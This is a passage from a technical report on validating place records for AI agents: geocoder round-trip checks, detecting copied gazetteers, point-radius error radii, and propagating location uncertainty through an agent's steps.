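The check worked in Bayamón because someone had taken a GPS reading at each delivery point, but an agent that starts from a name has no such reading. It can look up the name, convert the resulting coordinates to an address, and see whether the address has the same name and region. This might expose a bad match, such as a different El Triángulo in another province, but Padilla did not test this version.

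A database can also be internally consistent but wrong. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's point for Pretoria fell in a family's garden. A reverse search on that point would probably return the address of the house, and a forward search on the address would return nearly the same point. The offset would be a few metres, which would earn the best possible grade, although the point was meant to represent the whole city. A Honduran village that a gazetteer places 5.5 km from its true position could pass in the same way.

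The error rates may not apply elsewhere, because they come from a single municipality and one author's data. Padilla has not released the data, to protect the households' privacy, but the code is public, with 500 artificial points to try it on. Padilla checked 58 cases by hand, but chose them to cover different kinds of agreement and disagreement, so they can't show what share of the large offsets were real errors. Nominatim did well partly because volunteers mapped Puerto Rico in detail after Hurricane María in 2017. Google was also at a disadvantage, because Padilla did not test its separate address-validation service, which has special handling for Puerto Rico.

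The check is probably most useful before an agent is deployed. A developer with a few hundred reliable points from the area, such as past deliveries, can find out which geocoder works there and repeat the test after every update. Padilla suggests raising an alarm if the median offset exceeds 50 m or any single offset exceeds 2 km. Google's median offset in Bayamón was just within the 50 m limit.

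### The checks applied to Florencia

In 2013, the GeoNames record for Florencia gave the point 14.08333, −87.18333, the class "populated place" and the parent region Francisco Morazán, Honduras. The checks give these results:

| Check | Result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, equal or out of range | Passes | None |
| Inside the stated country and region | Passes | No sign of a gross error |
| Whole minutes | Fails: the products are 845 and −5,231 | Allow for an error of up to 1.3 km |
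| Another name on the same point | Needs the full file | If it fails, give no distance between the two |
| Same name and type within 2 km | Needs the full file | If it fails, treat the records as one place |
| Feature class | Fits the name, but the point is 2.5 km from that of Tegucigalpa | Probably part of the city |
| Round trip | No known starting point | Ask for the user's location |

An agent can safely use this record to give the distance from Florencia to another city, but not to choose between two clinics a few hundred metres apart. If the user shares their phone's location, the agent can measure from there instead of from Florencia's coordinates.

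## Comparing sources that may have copied from each other

A village that a gazetteer places 5.5 km from its true position can pass every check on the record itself, so an agent needs a second source to find the error. The comparison has five steps:

1. Find the entry in each source that describes the same place, using its name, position, type and parent region.
2. Decide how far apart two entries must be to count as disagreeing, given the precision of each source.
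3. Find out where each source got its data, so that copies don't count as extra votes.
4. Weigh the evidence that is left.
5. Accept one answer, keep several candidates, or abstain.

### Matching the records

According to the review by Wijegunarathna and colleagues, matching methods often combine three measures: how similar the names are, how far apart the places are, and how closely their types are related. A common measure for names is edit distance, the number of letters one must change, add or delete to turn one name into the other. The edit distance between "Florencia" and "Florence" is two. A developer can set a threshold for each measure by hand or let a program learn from examples how to combine the measures. *Combining Multiple String Similarity Metrics for Effective Toponym Matching* recommends the learned approach because it avoids tuning the thresholds by hand.

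Each measure fails for some places. *Omni Geometry Representation Learning vs Large Language Models for Geospatial Entity Resolution* (Wijegunarathna, Stock and Jones, 2025) gives examples from New Zealand. Queens Wharf and Te Wāpū o Queen are the same wharf, although the names look very different. Makara cemetery and its road match by name and overlap on the map, and only the type shows that they are two places. An agent that missed the difference in type would wrongly match the two, and might then report a conflict between two correct records.

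They also tested whether a language model could do the matching. They gave Llama 3, a small open model from 2024, pairs of records for shops and other points of interest in four cities. With only the records, which included coordinates, its average score was about 42 out of 100 (F1, which combines the share of reported matches that were real with the share of real matches it found). Adding the distance between the two points to the prompt raised the score to 59, and adding four solved examples as well raised it to 83. Their own specially trained model scored between 89 and 98 on the same data. A current large model would probably do better than Llama 3, but calculating the distance in code takes very little compute, so it is still worth doing.

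An agent can choose the wrong place even when a name matches only one record, because the right place may be missing from the gazetteer. Suppose two villages share a name and a gazetteer lists each independently with a probability of 65%. It will list exactly one of them in 2 × 0.65 × 0.35 = 45.5% of cases. The agent then sees no sign that the name is ambiguous, and half the time the listed village will be the wrong one.

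*A Method for Estimating the Precision of Placename Matching* (Doerr and Papagelis, 2007) applies this kind of reasoning to about 1,000 place names from a database of Roman stone monuments in Austria and Hungary. It estimates that 8.1% of the unique matches were false when the search covered the whole world, and 3.8% when it covered only the right country. Looser matching, which also accepted longer names containing the search phrase, raised these figures to 12.8% and 6.9%. The figures are estimates rather than counts of actual errors, and they come from a statistical model that assumes the gaps in the gazetteer are random. They still suggest that an agent should always include the country in its search, and the province if the user has given it.

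### When two points really disagree

Two sources can also give different locations for a place when both are right. IPUMS NHGIS, a project that maps historical US census data, gives the example of Denver in *Place Points*. GNIS puts the city's point at the Colorado State Capitol, in the historic centre. In the 1980s Denver annexed 53 square miles for a new airport, which moved the city's geographic centre several miles east. A source that uses the centre of the legal boundary will therefore place Denver several miles from the GNIS point.

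River coordinates can differ even more. GNIS uses the river's mouth, but according to the essay by Wikipedia editors, Wikipedia's rules call for the midpoint. For large towns, GNIS compilers chose a prominent civic feature such as the town hall or the main intersection, a choice that a report on the database calls "subjective".

To allow for such differences, an agent can add up the expected error of each source and the radius of the place, and treat two points as conflicting only if they are further apart than the total. For Florencia, the neighbourhood of Tegucigalpa, this could be 1.3 km for rounding to whole minutes, 0.1 km for a second point taken from a satellite image, and 0.5 km for the neighbourhood itself, or 1.9 km in total. A gap of 1.5 km would then not count as a conflict, but the 5.5 km shift on the Honduran coast would. If both sources round to whole minutes, the limit rises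 to 3.1 km. The rule will miss some real conflicts because it assumes that both errors are as large as possible and point in opposite directions.

For large places, comparing outlines is better than comparing points, if both sources have outlines. In another example from Wijegunarathna, Stock and Jones, two databases have points for Aoraki/Mount Cook National Park more than 7 km apart, but their outlines of the park overlap almost perfectly.

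Parent regions can also conflict when no one has made an error. The World Historical Gazetteer, a database for historians, compared the coordinates printed in an 1856 gazetteer with the region given for each place. In *A whole world, alphabetically* (2026), it reports many disagreements. Some were due to boundary changes since 1856, and the rest were real errors.

Very close agreement can also be a sign of copying. If two people independently mark the centre of a neighbourhood, each within 100 metres of its middle, their coordinates will match to five decimal places less than once in 20,000 tries. Two sources with identical coordinates have probably copied one another or a common source, unless both rounded to the same grid or used the same landmark.

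### What a copy is worth

Whether a place such as Jolly Dump is a settlement or only a railway siding is a yes-or-no question, which makes the effect of copying easy to calculate. Suppose a source lists a settlement with probability 0.95 if there is one and 0.20 if there is not. (These numbers are only for illustration, since nobody has measured the rates for GNIS.) Each independent listing then multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75. Starting from even odds, the results are:

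| Sources that list a settlement | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4.75 to 1 | 82.6% |
| Two, independent | 22.6 to 1 | 95.8% |
| Three, independent | 107 to 1 | 99.1% |
| One, plus two that copied it | 4.75 to 1 | 82.6% |
| One, plus two that copied 80% of their entries from it | 6.6 to 1 | 86.8% |

The full copies add no evidence, because they would list a settlement whether or not it existed, but partial copies add a little, because their compilers may have checked this entry themselves. In the last row, each copy multiplies the odds by (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95) / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.20), or about 1.18.

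The difference between 99.1% and 82.6% can decide how the agent treats contrary evidence. Suppose a satellite image shows no buildings, and that this happens for 10% of real settlements (because of trees or cloud, say) and 90% of places that are not settlements. The image divides the odds of a settlement by nine. An agent that treated the three sources as independent would still be 92.3% sure of a settlement, while one that knew two of them were copies would put the probability at 34.5%, so it would not send a driver there for fuel.

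### Finding copies through shared mistakes

The best way to find out who copied whom is to read the documentation. Getty, for example, names the sources it draws on. If the documentation doesn't list sources, shared mistakes in the data can reveal copying. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) points out that a question usually has one true answer and many false ones. Two careful compilers will often agree because both are right, but they will rarely make the same mistake by chance.

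Their method compares all the entries that two sources have in common. It counts the entries where both give the same true value (k<sub>t</sub>), the same false value (k<sub>f</sub>) and different values (k<sub>d</sub>). Rearranged, their formula gives the odds that one source copied from the other:

odds = α/(1 − α) × (1 + cε/(1 − ε))^k<sub>t</sub> × ((cn + ε − cε)/ε)^k<sub>f</sub> × (1 − c)^k<sub>d</sub>

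Here α is the probability of copying before looking at the data, ε is the error rate of a source, c is the share of its values that a copier copies, and n is the number of possible false values for each entry. Their experiment on real data used α = 0.2, ε = 0.2, c = 0.8 and n = 100. The odds of copying then start at 1 to 4. Each shared truth multiplies them by 1.2, each shared mistake multiplies them by about 400, and each difference divides them by 5.

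Suppose two gazetteers agree on ten villages. If all ten entries are correct, the probability of copying is about 61%. If nine are correct and the tenth has the same mistake in both, the probability is 99.8%. If they share that mistake but differ on three other villages, it is still about 80%. The misspelled neighbourhood names that spread from one map of Detroit to many websites are an example of shared mistakes that point to copying.

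The factor of 400 depends on there being many possible wrong values. A name can be misspelled in many ways, but a feature class may have only a few plausible wrong values. With five, a shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by only about 20. The formula also assumes that all false values are equally likely, which is not true of rounded coordinates. Two compilers who independently round the same village's coordinates to the nearest minute will get the same slightly wrong point, which the method would count as a sign of copying. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015) reports a related problem with stock data, where similar numbers led to many false detections.

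*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that looking for shared mistakes becomes an ineffective way to detect copying when the source being copied is good, because there are few mistakes to share. This copying does less harm because most of the copied entries are right, but the copies still add no evidence about the few that are wrong.

### Estimating accuracy and copying together

Recognising a shared mistake requires knowing which values are false, which is what the comparison is meant to establish. To solve this, Dong and colleagues' program starts by treating all sources as equally accurate. It then estimates which sources copied, works out the most probable value for each entry while discounting the copies, and uses these values to update the accuracy of each source. It repeats these steps until the accuracies barely change.

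A more accurate source gets more weight. In *Data Fusion* (2015), a later account of the method by the same researchers, the weight of a source with accuracy A is log(nA/(1 − A)), where n is the number of possible false values, multiplied by the probability that the source did not copy the value. When n is 5, a source that is right 97% of the time has about two and a half times the weight of one that is right 60% of the time. The program has to account for copying from the first round onward. Otherwise, a source with many copies can win the first vote, and the program then takes the mistakes it shares with its copies for shared truths.

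The researchers tested the method on lists of authors for 1,263 computer-science books, as given by 877 online bookshops. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books:

| Method | Author lists correct |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71% |
| Weighing by accuracy only | 79% |
| Discounting copies only | 83% |
| Both | 87% |
| Both, and counting similar lists as partial support | 89% |

Discounting copies helped more than any other single change. How often other bookshops seemed to copy a shop was a poor guide to its quality. A majority vote among only the ten shops that seemed to be copied most was right for just 58% of the books.

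In simulations where 80% of the sources were copies, weighing sources by accuracy without looking for copying gave worse results than a simple majority vote, because sources that agreed with their own copies appeared accurate and gained more weight. In simulations with copy detection, even 1,000 copiers could not get one false value accepted over 25 other sources if they copied all their other values from the same source. But six copiers succeeded when they copied only half of their other values and chose the rest at random, because they looked independent.

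This method needs many entries to compare, so an agent can't run it on a single question. A developer could run it in advance on the records for a whole country and store which sources seem to depend on each other. A bigger problem is that there are only a handful of large gazetteers, compared with 877 bookshops. If most gazetteers inherited the same error from the NGA, the program might label the error as correct. For gazetteers, written evidence of where the data came from is probably more reliable than statistics.

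### The model's memory as a source

An agent can also compare a record with what its model learned in training. Welscher, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Ask an LLM?*, tested nine small open models on 4,381 mentions of places in local news articles. Each model received the text with one place name marked and had to give the country, the state or province, and the county or district. The table shows their F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1. The largest model, with 42 billion parameters, performed worst.

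| Level | Best score | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| State or province | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| County or district | 0.87 | 0.58 |

An agent can use these scores to judge how seriously to take a disagreement. Suppose a gazetteer is right 99% of the time at every level, the best scores roughly equal the share of correct answers, and the model's mistakes are unrelated to the gazetteer's. When the two disagree and one of them is right, the model is right half the time about the country, about one time in ten about the state, and one time in 16 about the county. A disagreement is therefore a strong reason to look further if it is about the country, but a weak one if it is about the county. The agent should not simply replace the record with its memory in either case.

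The figures may be too optimistic for an agent that starts with only a name, because these models could use clues in the article. About three-quarters of the places were in North America. The models did badly on some places elsewhere. On average, they gave no district for 90% of the mentions in Gori, in the country of Georgia. Welscher and colleagues suggest that the models confused the country with the US state, but that would more likely produce a wrong district than a blank. Larger commercial models probably hold more geographic information, but the study didn't include any.

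Welscher and colleagues also warn against adding a model's guess about the county to a geocoder query, because a wrong detail may do more harm than a missing one. An agent looking for El Triángulo should include the province in its query if the user named it, but should not fill in a district from memory.

A model's memory is not an independent source either, because language models learn from web text that includes Wikipedia and many pages generated from GeoNames and GNIS. A model that remembers Jolly Dump as a community may have learned this from an article or a hotel page based on GNIS. Asking a second model would help little if it learned from the same pages. How much of a model's geographic memory comes from these databases is unknown, and this test can't show it. The test's answer key used GeoNames coordinates, so a model that repeated a GeoNames error would have been marked correct.

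For these reasons, an agent should give little weight to its memory when that memory agrees with a gazetteer. Disagreement is more informative, because a model that had only learned a copy of the gazetteer's record would have agreed with it.

### Sources with a different origin

The most useful second source is one whose makers obtained their information in a different way. It may answer only part of the question:

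| Source | What it can confirm | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite or aerial image | Whether there are buildings, and where | Doesn't show the name |
| Census | Whether people live there, and in which region | Its points may come from a gazetteer |
| Official map | Name and position | May be where the gazetteer got its entry |
| Postal data | Whether addresses in the area are in use | Postal areas often don't match communities |
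| Property records | Whether there are homes near the point | Often cover only one state or country |

A source can be independent for one question and not for another. The population figures in IPUMS NHGIS, for example, come from the Census Bureau, so they are independent evidence that a town exists. But NHGIS copied its coordinates from GNIS wherever it could, so they can't confirm a GNIS position.

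The project's staff checked their work against sources of a different origin. They laid their points over scanned census maps from 1930 to 1970 to look for discrepancies, and compared their count of places in each state with the printed census volumes. They also looked for points outside the right state, which appeared when a name had matched a GNIS record for a place in another state.

Official maps need similar care. Most GNIS entries came from a Geological Survey map series, so checking an entry against one of those maps can reveal a transcription error but not an error in the map itself. To find a map error, an agent needs a source such as property records, which showed that some supposed communities in Wisconsin had no homes nearby.

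The USGS explains that the Postal Service creates ZIP codes only for delivering mail, and that the codes don't necessarily correspond to the communities in GNIS. A postal address that gives a different town name from the gazetteer therefore may not contradict it.

Satellite images can locate a place more precisely than most gazetteers, but an agent would need a model that can interpret them reliably. In their review, Wijegunarathna and colleagues mention research that used satellite images to estimate the extent of places and aerial images to detect changes in their boundaries. For a single village, it may be simpler to ask the user to look at the map.

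### Accept, keep several candidates or abstain

If every remaining candidate leads to the same answer, the agent can use any of them without deciding which source is right. For example, two points for Florencia that are 1.5 km apart give nearly the same distance to another city.

If the candidates lead to different answers, the agent should keep them all until it finds evidence that tells them apart. Two records for El Triángulo that lie 600 km apart are probably two places, and asking the user for the province will settle which one they mean. Averaging the two points would give a location that neither source supports.

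If the evidence is too weak to support any answer, the agent should abstain, but it may still be able to answer part of the question. The World Historical Gazetteer recommends treating "we know where it is but not what it is" as a proper result. That result would suit Jolly Dump, whose coordinates may well be right even though its feature class is wrong.

### When to stop checking

A second lookup takes time, may cost money, and sometimes produces a false conflict that the agent has to resolve. It is worth doing if p × d × L > c, where p is the probability that the current answer is wrong by enough to matter, d is the probability that the second source would reveal this, L is the harm from a wrong answer, and c is the burden of the lookup, measured in the same units as L. Suppose one answer in 50 is wrong by enough to matter. If an independent source would reveal 60% of these errors, the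 lookup is worth doing when L is more than about 83 times c. If the second source is mostly a copy and would reveal only 5%, L would have to be more than 1,000 times c.

An agent can therefore often stop after one lookup. If the question is which country a city is in, almost no plausible error would change the answer, so p is close to zero. For directions to a hospital, L is large enough to justify several checks. Developers can also avoid many second lookups by choosing a more accurate first source. In Padilla's test in Puerto Rico, one geocoder made far fewer large errors than another.

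Each additional source also helps less. In the settlement example, a second independent source raised the probability by 13 percentage points and a third by 3. Beyond a certain number, more sources can make the answer worse. In one data set in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, most methods gave their best results with nine sources, then got considerably worse as low-quality copiers were added. Three methods stayed almost level, including Dong and colleagues' method that considers both accuracy and copying. The best single source provided 91% of the correct values, slightly less than the best combination of sources.

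## Carrying location uncertainty through to the answer

A location will often still be uncertain after an agent has checked the record and compared its sources. The agent may have the right place but imprecise coordinates, as with Florencia, whose coordinates were rounded to whole minutes. Or it may have the wrong place, such as a second El Triángulo in another province. Imprecise coordinates usually change a distance by a kilometre or two, while a wrong place can make the whole answer worthless. The agent needs a different calculation for each kind of error.

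### An imprecise point

A point's error radius is the farthest the true place should be from it. For rounded coordinates, it can be calculated from the rounding step. At 14° north, in central Honduras, a minute of latitude is about 1.84 km and a minute of longitude about 1.80 km. Rounding to the nearest minute can move a point by up to half of each, so the error radius is √(0.92² + 0.90²), or about 1.3 km. Most errors are smaller. If the true place is equally likely to be anywhere in the rectangle that rounds to the point, the root mean square error (an average that gives extra weight to large errors) is √((0.92² + 0.90²)/3), or about 0.74 km.

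Suppose a user asks whether a village has a clinic within 5 km. The village's coordinates are rounded to the nearest minute, and the clinic, whose position is exact, lies due north at a computed distance of 4.6 km. An agent that ignores the rounding will answer yes, but the true distance could be anywhere from 3.7 to 5.6 km. The north-south error is up to 0.92 km either way. If we consider only that error, the clinic is within 5 km unless the village is more than 0.4 km south of its recorded point. The chance that the clinic is within 5 km is therefore (0.92 + 0.40)/(2 × 0.92), or about 72%. The east-west error slightly increases the true distance on average, which lowers the chance to about 70%.

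The same calculation for other distances shows when the rounding matters:

| Computed distance | Chance that the clinic is within 5 km |
|---|---|
| 4.0 km | Almost 100% |
| 4.2 km | 92% |
| 4.6 km | 70% |
| 5.0 km | 49% |
| 5.4 km | 27% |
| 6.0 km | 0% |

If the computed distance is more than a kilometre from the limit, the agent can give a plain yes or no.

These figures are optimistic because they assume rounding is the only error. In Ahlers's comparison with satellite images, some places in Honduras with coordinates rounded to whole minutes were further off than rounding alone could make them. If the village's point had the same shift as some towns on the Caribbean coast, 5.5 km to the west-northwest, the clinic would really be about 8.4 km away. Nobody has counted how many records are shifted like this, but if one in ten were, the chance of a clinic within 5 km would fall from 70% to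 63%.

If the clinic's point came from the same faulty source, however, both points would have shifted together, so the errors would cancel and the distance between the points would still be right. The errors would not cancel if the agent measured from the user's phone.

### Possibly the wrong place

Suppose the search returns two villages with the same name, 60 km apart, and the evidence favours the first by 80 to 20. The weighted average of their coordinates is 12 km from the first village and 48 km from the second, possibly in a forest. Adding a radius doesn't help much, because a circle that covers both villages has a radius of at least 30 km, and the village cannot be in most of it. If the agent picks one of the villages, its error will be close to either zero or 60 km, and a single point with a radius cannot represent that.

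The agent should instead keep both candidates with their weights and do the calculation for each. If candidate i has weight w<sub>i</sub> and a chance p<sub>i</sub> of satisfying the user's condition, the overall chance is:

P = w<sub>1</sub>p<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + …

Suppose the nearest clinic is 4.6 km from the first village and 12 km from the second. The chance of a clinic within 5 km is then 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0, or 56%. The weighted average distance, 6.1 km, is wrong for both villages, so the agent should keep the two distances separate.

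Doubt about the place can sometimes strengthen an answer. If the second village had a clinic 1 km away, the chance would rise to 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 1, or 76%. The calculation also helps the agent decide what to ask. The department's name would settle which village the user means but leave the rounding error, while a phone location would resolve both.

The weights are harder to obtain than the distances. *Historical collaborative geocoding* (Cura, Dumenieu and colleagues, 2018) describes a geocoder for nineteenth- and twentieth-century Paris that can return several matches for an address. It scores them on spelling, date, level of detail and positional accuracy, and users can change how much each counts. Old place names often need this kind of matching. London's Crystal Palace burned down in 1936, and the name now refers to a residential area, so a modern geocoder may return the wrong place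 without any sign of a problem.

A match score can rank candidates, but it is not a probability. To turn scores into probabilities, a developer would have to test the geocoder on places with known locations and count how often matches with a given score are right. The candidates' weights should also allow for the possibility that the gazetteer doesn't list the place. Doerr and Papagelis estimated 3.8% false matches within the right country, so a single match might get a weight of about 96% rather than 100%.

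### The same calculation by random sampling

When several errors combine, formulas get awkward, and it is easier to let a program try out many possible positions. For the clinic question, it would work like this:

1. Pick one of the two villages at random, choosing the first 80% of the time.
2. Move its point by a random amount, up to 0.92 km north or south and up to 0.90 km east or west.
3. If the clinics' points are imprecise too, move them as well. Use the same shift for points that share an error.
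4. Find the clinic nearest to the moved village and calculate the distance.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times and count how often the distance is 5 km or less.

The share should be about 56%, as before, and with this many repetitions it will rarely be off by more than one percentage point. If the program has the clinic locations stored, it needs no further calls to the language model or the geocoder. Step 4 has to be inside the loop because moving the village may change which clinic is nearest.

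The program can also discard positions that land in the sea or outside the right province. *Georeferencing Best Practices* (Chapman and Wieczorek, 2020) describes a similar refinement that combines a circle of possible locations with other map data, such as elevation.

Sampling accounts only for the errors that the developer includes. To allow for the shifted towns on the Honduran coast, the developer could add a weighted candidate 5.5 km east-southeast of the recorded point, but the weight would be a guess until someone counts the shifted records.

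### The point-radius method

Natural history museums had to solve a similar problem, because many of their specimens came with only a written description of where they were found. Wieczorek, Guo and Hijmans (2004), in *The point-radius method for georeferencing locality descriptions and calculating associated uncertainty*, report that 88% of nearly 300,000 localities in 17 North American mammal collections had no coordinates. Of the records with coordinates, 78% had no information about the area the coordinates covered or the method used to determine them.

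The point-radius method describes each location as a point and a radius that should cover every position consistent with the description. The radius combines up to six sources of error: the size of the named place, an unknown datum (the model of the Earth's shape that the coordinates refer to), the map's scale, and imprecision in distances, directions and coordinates.

For the California locality "6 km E (via Highway 58) of Bakersfield", for example, the collector may have measured from the city's centre or from its eastern edge, 3 km away, which adds 3 km to the uncertainty radius. A distance given in whole kilometres adds 1 km, and a map at a scale of 1:100,000 adds 0.051 km, for a total of 4.051 km.

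A vague direction needs some geometry. For "9 km NE of Bakersfield", the true direction could be 22.5° to either side. If d is the stated distance, d′ the sum of the distance errors and α the possible error in direction, the radius is:

e = √((d + d′ − d cos α)² + (d sin α)²)

With d = 9 km, d′ = 4.119 km and α = 22.5°, this gives about 5.9 km.

Wieczorek and his colleagues add the maximum errors, which gives 4.051 km in the highway example. The usual statistical method for combining independent errors, taking the square root of the sum of their squares, would give 3.2 km. Wieczorek and his colleagues point out that many of these errors don't follow a normal distribution, and that nobody can say what the typical error in interpreting "west" is. Because their radius adds maximum errors, it is an upper limit, and most true locations should be well inside it.

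An agent needs to know whether an uncertainty radius is a typical error or a maximum. According to Chapman and Wieczorek, the accuracy that a phone or GPS receiver displays is a radius with only about a 50% chance of containing the true position, and they recommend at least doubling it to reach 95%. A museum's 20 m is a maximum, so an agent should not treat it as equivalent to a phone's 20 m.

For coordinates given to the minute, Chapman and Wieczorek list an uncertainty of 2,615 m at the equator and 2,450 m at 30° latitude, about twice the 1.3 km for Florencia. They allow an error of a full minute in each direction, which would also cover coordinates whose seconds were cut off instead of rounded. Ahlers's satellite check suggests rounding in Honduras, so half a minute is enough there. If a developer doesn't know how a source shortened its coordinates, the larger figure is safer.

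The size of the place adds to this uncertainty. Wieczorek and colleagues add a town's full width to the radius if the gazetteer includes no explanation of where in the town its point lies. For a neighbourhood 1 km across, that would bring the radius to 2.3 km. The clinic calculation above left out the village's size, so its 70% applies to the middle of the village and not to a house at the edge.

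An unknown datum matters less in most countries. In the contiguous United States, confusing the two most common datums moves a point by at most 104 m. Chapman and Wieczorek put the worst case worldwide at 5,359 m. A mistaken datum could therefore only just explain the shift of roughly 5.5 km on the Honduran coast.

### A field that keeps the radius with the point

A radius is useful only if it stays with the coordinates. Darwin Core, a standard for sharing biological records, has a field for it called "coordinateUncertaintyInMeters". The *Changed terms report* from TDWG, which maintains the standard, defines the value as the radius of the smallest circle that contains the whole location, and does not allow zero. A developer could add a similar compulsory field to place search results, so that no program can drop the radius as one did in the Pretoria case.

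Optional fields often stay empty. Chapman and Wieczorek cite a preliminary count from April 2019 in which only 26% of 7.2 million distinct locations of plant records in the GBIF database had coordinates with both a datum and an uncertainty.

The point-radius method does not cover doubt about which place is meant. Wieczorek and colleagues use "San Jose, Mexico" as an example of a description that could fit several places, and advise curators to leave the coordinates blank and record the reason. Chapman and Wieczorek mention probabilistic methods, but their guide does not cover them because there were no tools for them. Leaving the coordinates blank is reasonable for a museum, since a specimen can wait for a researcher to go through the collector's notes. An agent usually has a user waiting, so it makes more sense to keep the candidate places.

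### Quality flags

Some databases attach a grade instead of a distance. Teber, Weynants and colleagues (2025), in *Geo-Disasters*, located 9,217 floods, storms and other climate-related disasters from an international database that names the affected regions and, since 2000, also gives an official code for most of them. They gave each of the 45,121 locations one of four flags:

| Flag | How the location was found |
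|---|---|
| 1 | From a region code in the disaster database |
| 2 | Through GeoNames, with a name that exactly matches an official region |
| 3 | Through GeoNames, with a similar name or only a matching province |
| 4 | None of these, so the risk of error is unknown |

Each disaster then gets the worst flag of any of its locations. A 1991 cold wave in France affected five regions, two with flag 2, one with flag 3 and two with flag 4, so the whole event gets flag 4. Under this rule, 80% of the disasters have the best flag, compared with 87% of the individual locations. Anyone who needs more detail can still use the original flags.

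These flags mainly address the risk of identifying the wrong place. That risk is considerable in the United States, where 1,730 of the 3,144 counties share their name with a county in another state. An earlier data set without flags placed Hurricane Irma, which reached Florida in 2017, in California and Wisconsin as well. Teber and colleagues compared 5,620 disasters that appear in both data sets and found that the mapped areas differed noticeably for about half of them.

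An agent could use the same rule and treat an answer based on one doubtful lookup and four good ones as doubtful. But a flag can't be converted into a probability that a clinic is within 5 km. It also describes only how well a name matched, so a village with the right name but coordinates 5.5 km off would get a good flag. And a bad flag means only that Teber and colleagues had no way to confirm a location, which may still be correct.

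### Doubt that builds up over an agent's steps

Error radii and flags describe the data. Researchers have also tried to estimate how uncertain the agent is after several steps, each depending on the ones before. They usually test an estimate by how well it separates wrong answers from right ones. The standard score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher estimated uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect estimate 1.

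Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, combine the uncertainty of all N steps:

U<sub>agent</sub> = √((1/N) × Σ (W<sub>i</sub>U<sub>i</sub>)²)

U<sub>i</sub> is the uncertainty of step i, calculated from the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote. W<sub>i</sub> is a weight that should be higher when the agent seems to have gone off track. A smaller language model measures how far the step has drifted from the question and how poorly the tool's result fits the agent's action. A statistical model trained on hand-labelled examples turns these measurements into the weight.

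They tested the method on agents that answered questions with the help of a search tool. The table gives AUROC scores for two of the three question sets:

| Questions and model | Best method without combining steps | All steps weighted equally | SAUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Llama 3 8B | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.771 |
| HotpotQA, Llama 3 70B | 0.669 | 0.728 | 0.755 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 0.772 | 0.782 | 0.778 |
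| StrategyQA, Llama 3 8B | 0.599 | 0.584 | 0.787 |
| StrategyQA, Llama 3 70B | 0.610 | 0.629 | 0.783 |
| StrategyQA, GPT-4o | 0.710 | 0.723 | 0.809 |

The gains on StrategyQA are large, though it had only 229 questions. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o gained almost nothing, and equal weights did slightly better than the trained ones.

Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, split the uncertainty of each decision into a part that arises at that step and a part inherited from earlier ones:

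H(y<sub>t</sub> | x) = H(y<sub>t</sub> | y<sub>1</sub>, …, y<sub>t−1</sub>, x) + Σ I(y<sub>t</sub>; y<sub>i</sub> | y<sub>i+1</sub>, …, y<sub>t−1</sub>, x)

Here x is the task and y<sub>t</sub> is the decision at step t. H is entropy, which measures how widely the possible decisions vary, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing an earlier decision narrows down the current one. The sum runs over all earlier steps.

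Calculating this uncertainty exactly would mean following every possible path, so the program estimates it by running the task ten times and drawing ten alternative decisions at each step. If the alternatives at one step differ a lot from the decision the agent took, more uncertainty carries over to the following steps. For example, if an agent sometimes searched for El Triángulo in one province and sometimes in another, the distance it calculates would be more uncertain too.

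Across five models, the method's average AUROC on computer tasks in Linux was 0.771, against 0.748 for the best existing method. On StrategyQA it was 0.628, against 0.593. These are modest gains for a method that needs so many samples. The inherited part seems to matter, since leaving it out lowered the scores on the Linux tasks by 4 to 7 percentage points.

Both methods average over the steps in some way, which can hide a single bad lookup. If nine steps have an uncertainty of 0.1 and one has 1.0, the first formula gives 0.33 with equal weights. When the whole answer depends on that one step, the worst-flag rule from *Geo-Disasters* better reflects the answer's uncertainty.

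Newer methods track which steps depend on which. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) represents an agent's reasoning steps and tool calls as a graph and passes uncertainty along its connections. A distance calculated from the village's position would then include the uncertainty in that position, but not the uncertainty in an unrelated weather lookup. The paper reports better results than previous methods for agents and earlier detection of failures.

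*LProp* (2026) points out that any single score, such as "70% confident", omits the alternatives, so a later step can't go back to them when new evidence arrives. If the user later mentions a river, an agent that kept both villages as candidates can check which is near one. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly argues that passing uncertainty only forward, from the first step to the last, is not enough for agents that interact with users and tools along the way.

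### Whether a model's confidence can reveal a false record

These estimates depend largely on how the model behaves, and a false record may not change its behaviour. Suppose a gazetteer record gives the right name, type and province for a village but places it 5.5 km from its true position. The model copies the coordinates into its next call with high confidence, because the next words are easy to predict. U<sub>i</sub> in Zhao and colleagues' formula is then low, and W<sub>i</sub> probably stays low too, because the record matches the search.

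Sampling the model's decisions has the same limitation. Duan and colleagues assume that the agent's decisions fully determine what its tools return, and they leave the tool results out of the formula. If all ten runs look up the village in the same gazetteer, all ten get the same wrong point and the same wrong distance. Their method passes on no uncertainty from a step where every sample agrees.

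A clear but false record could make a model more confident than it would be with no record. If asked repeatedly where a small village is, the model might give ten different positions from memory, but the same position every time after reading the record. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026), which studies groups of agents, describes the general problem that an output can appear confident but be unreliable because of an earlier error in the chain. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Duan and colleagues tested their method with deliberately corrupted tools, so how far a false record would lower the measured uncertainty is an open question.

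Model-based confidence can still be of some use here. If the model knows that a town is on the coast and the record puts it in the mountains, the conflict may show up as hesitation or as disagreement between runs. In Yang and colleagues' arithmetic test, two models often mentioned such a conflict in their reasoning but gave the corrupted result anyway. This works only for places the model knows something about, though, and agents most need a gazetteer for places the model knows nothing about.

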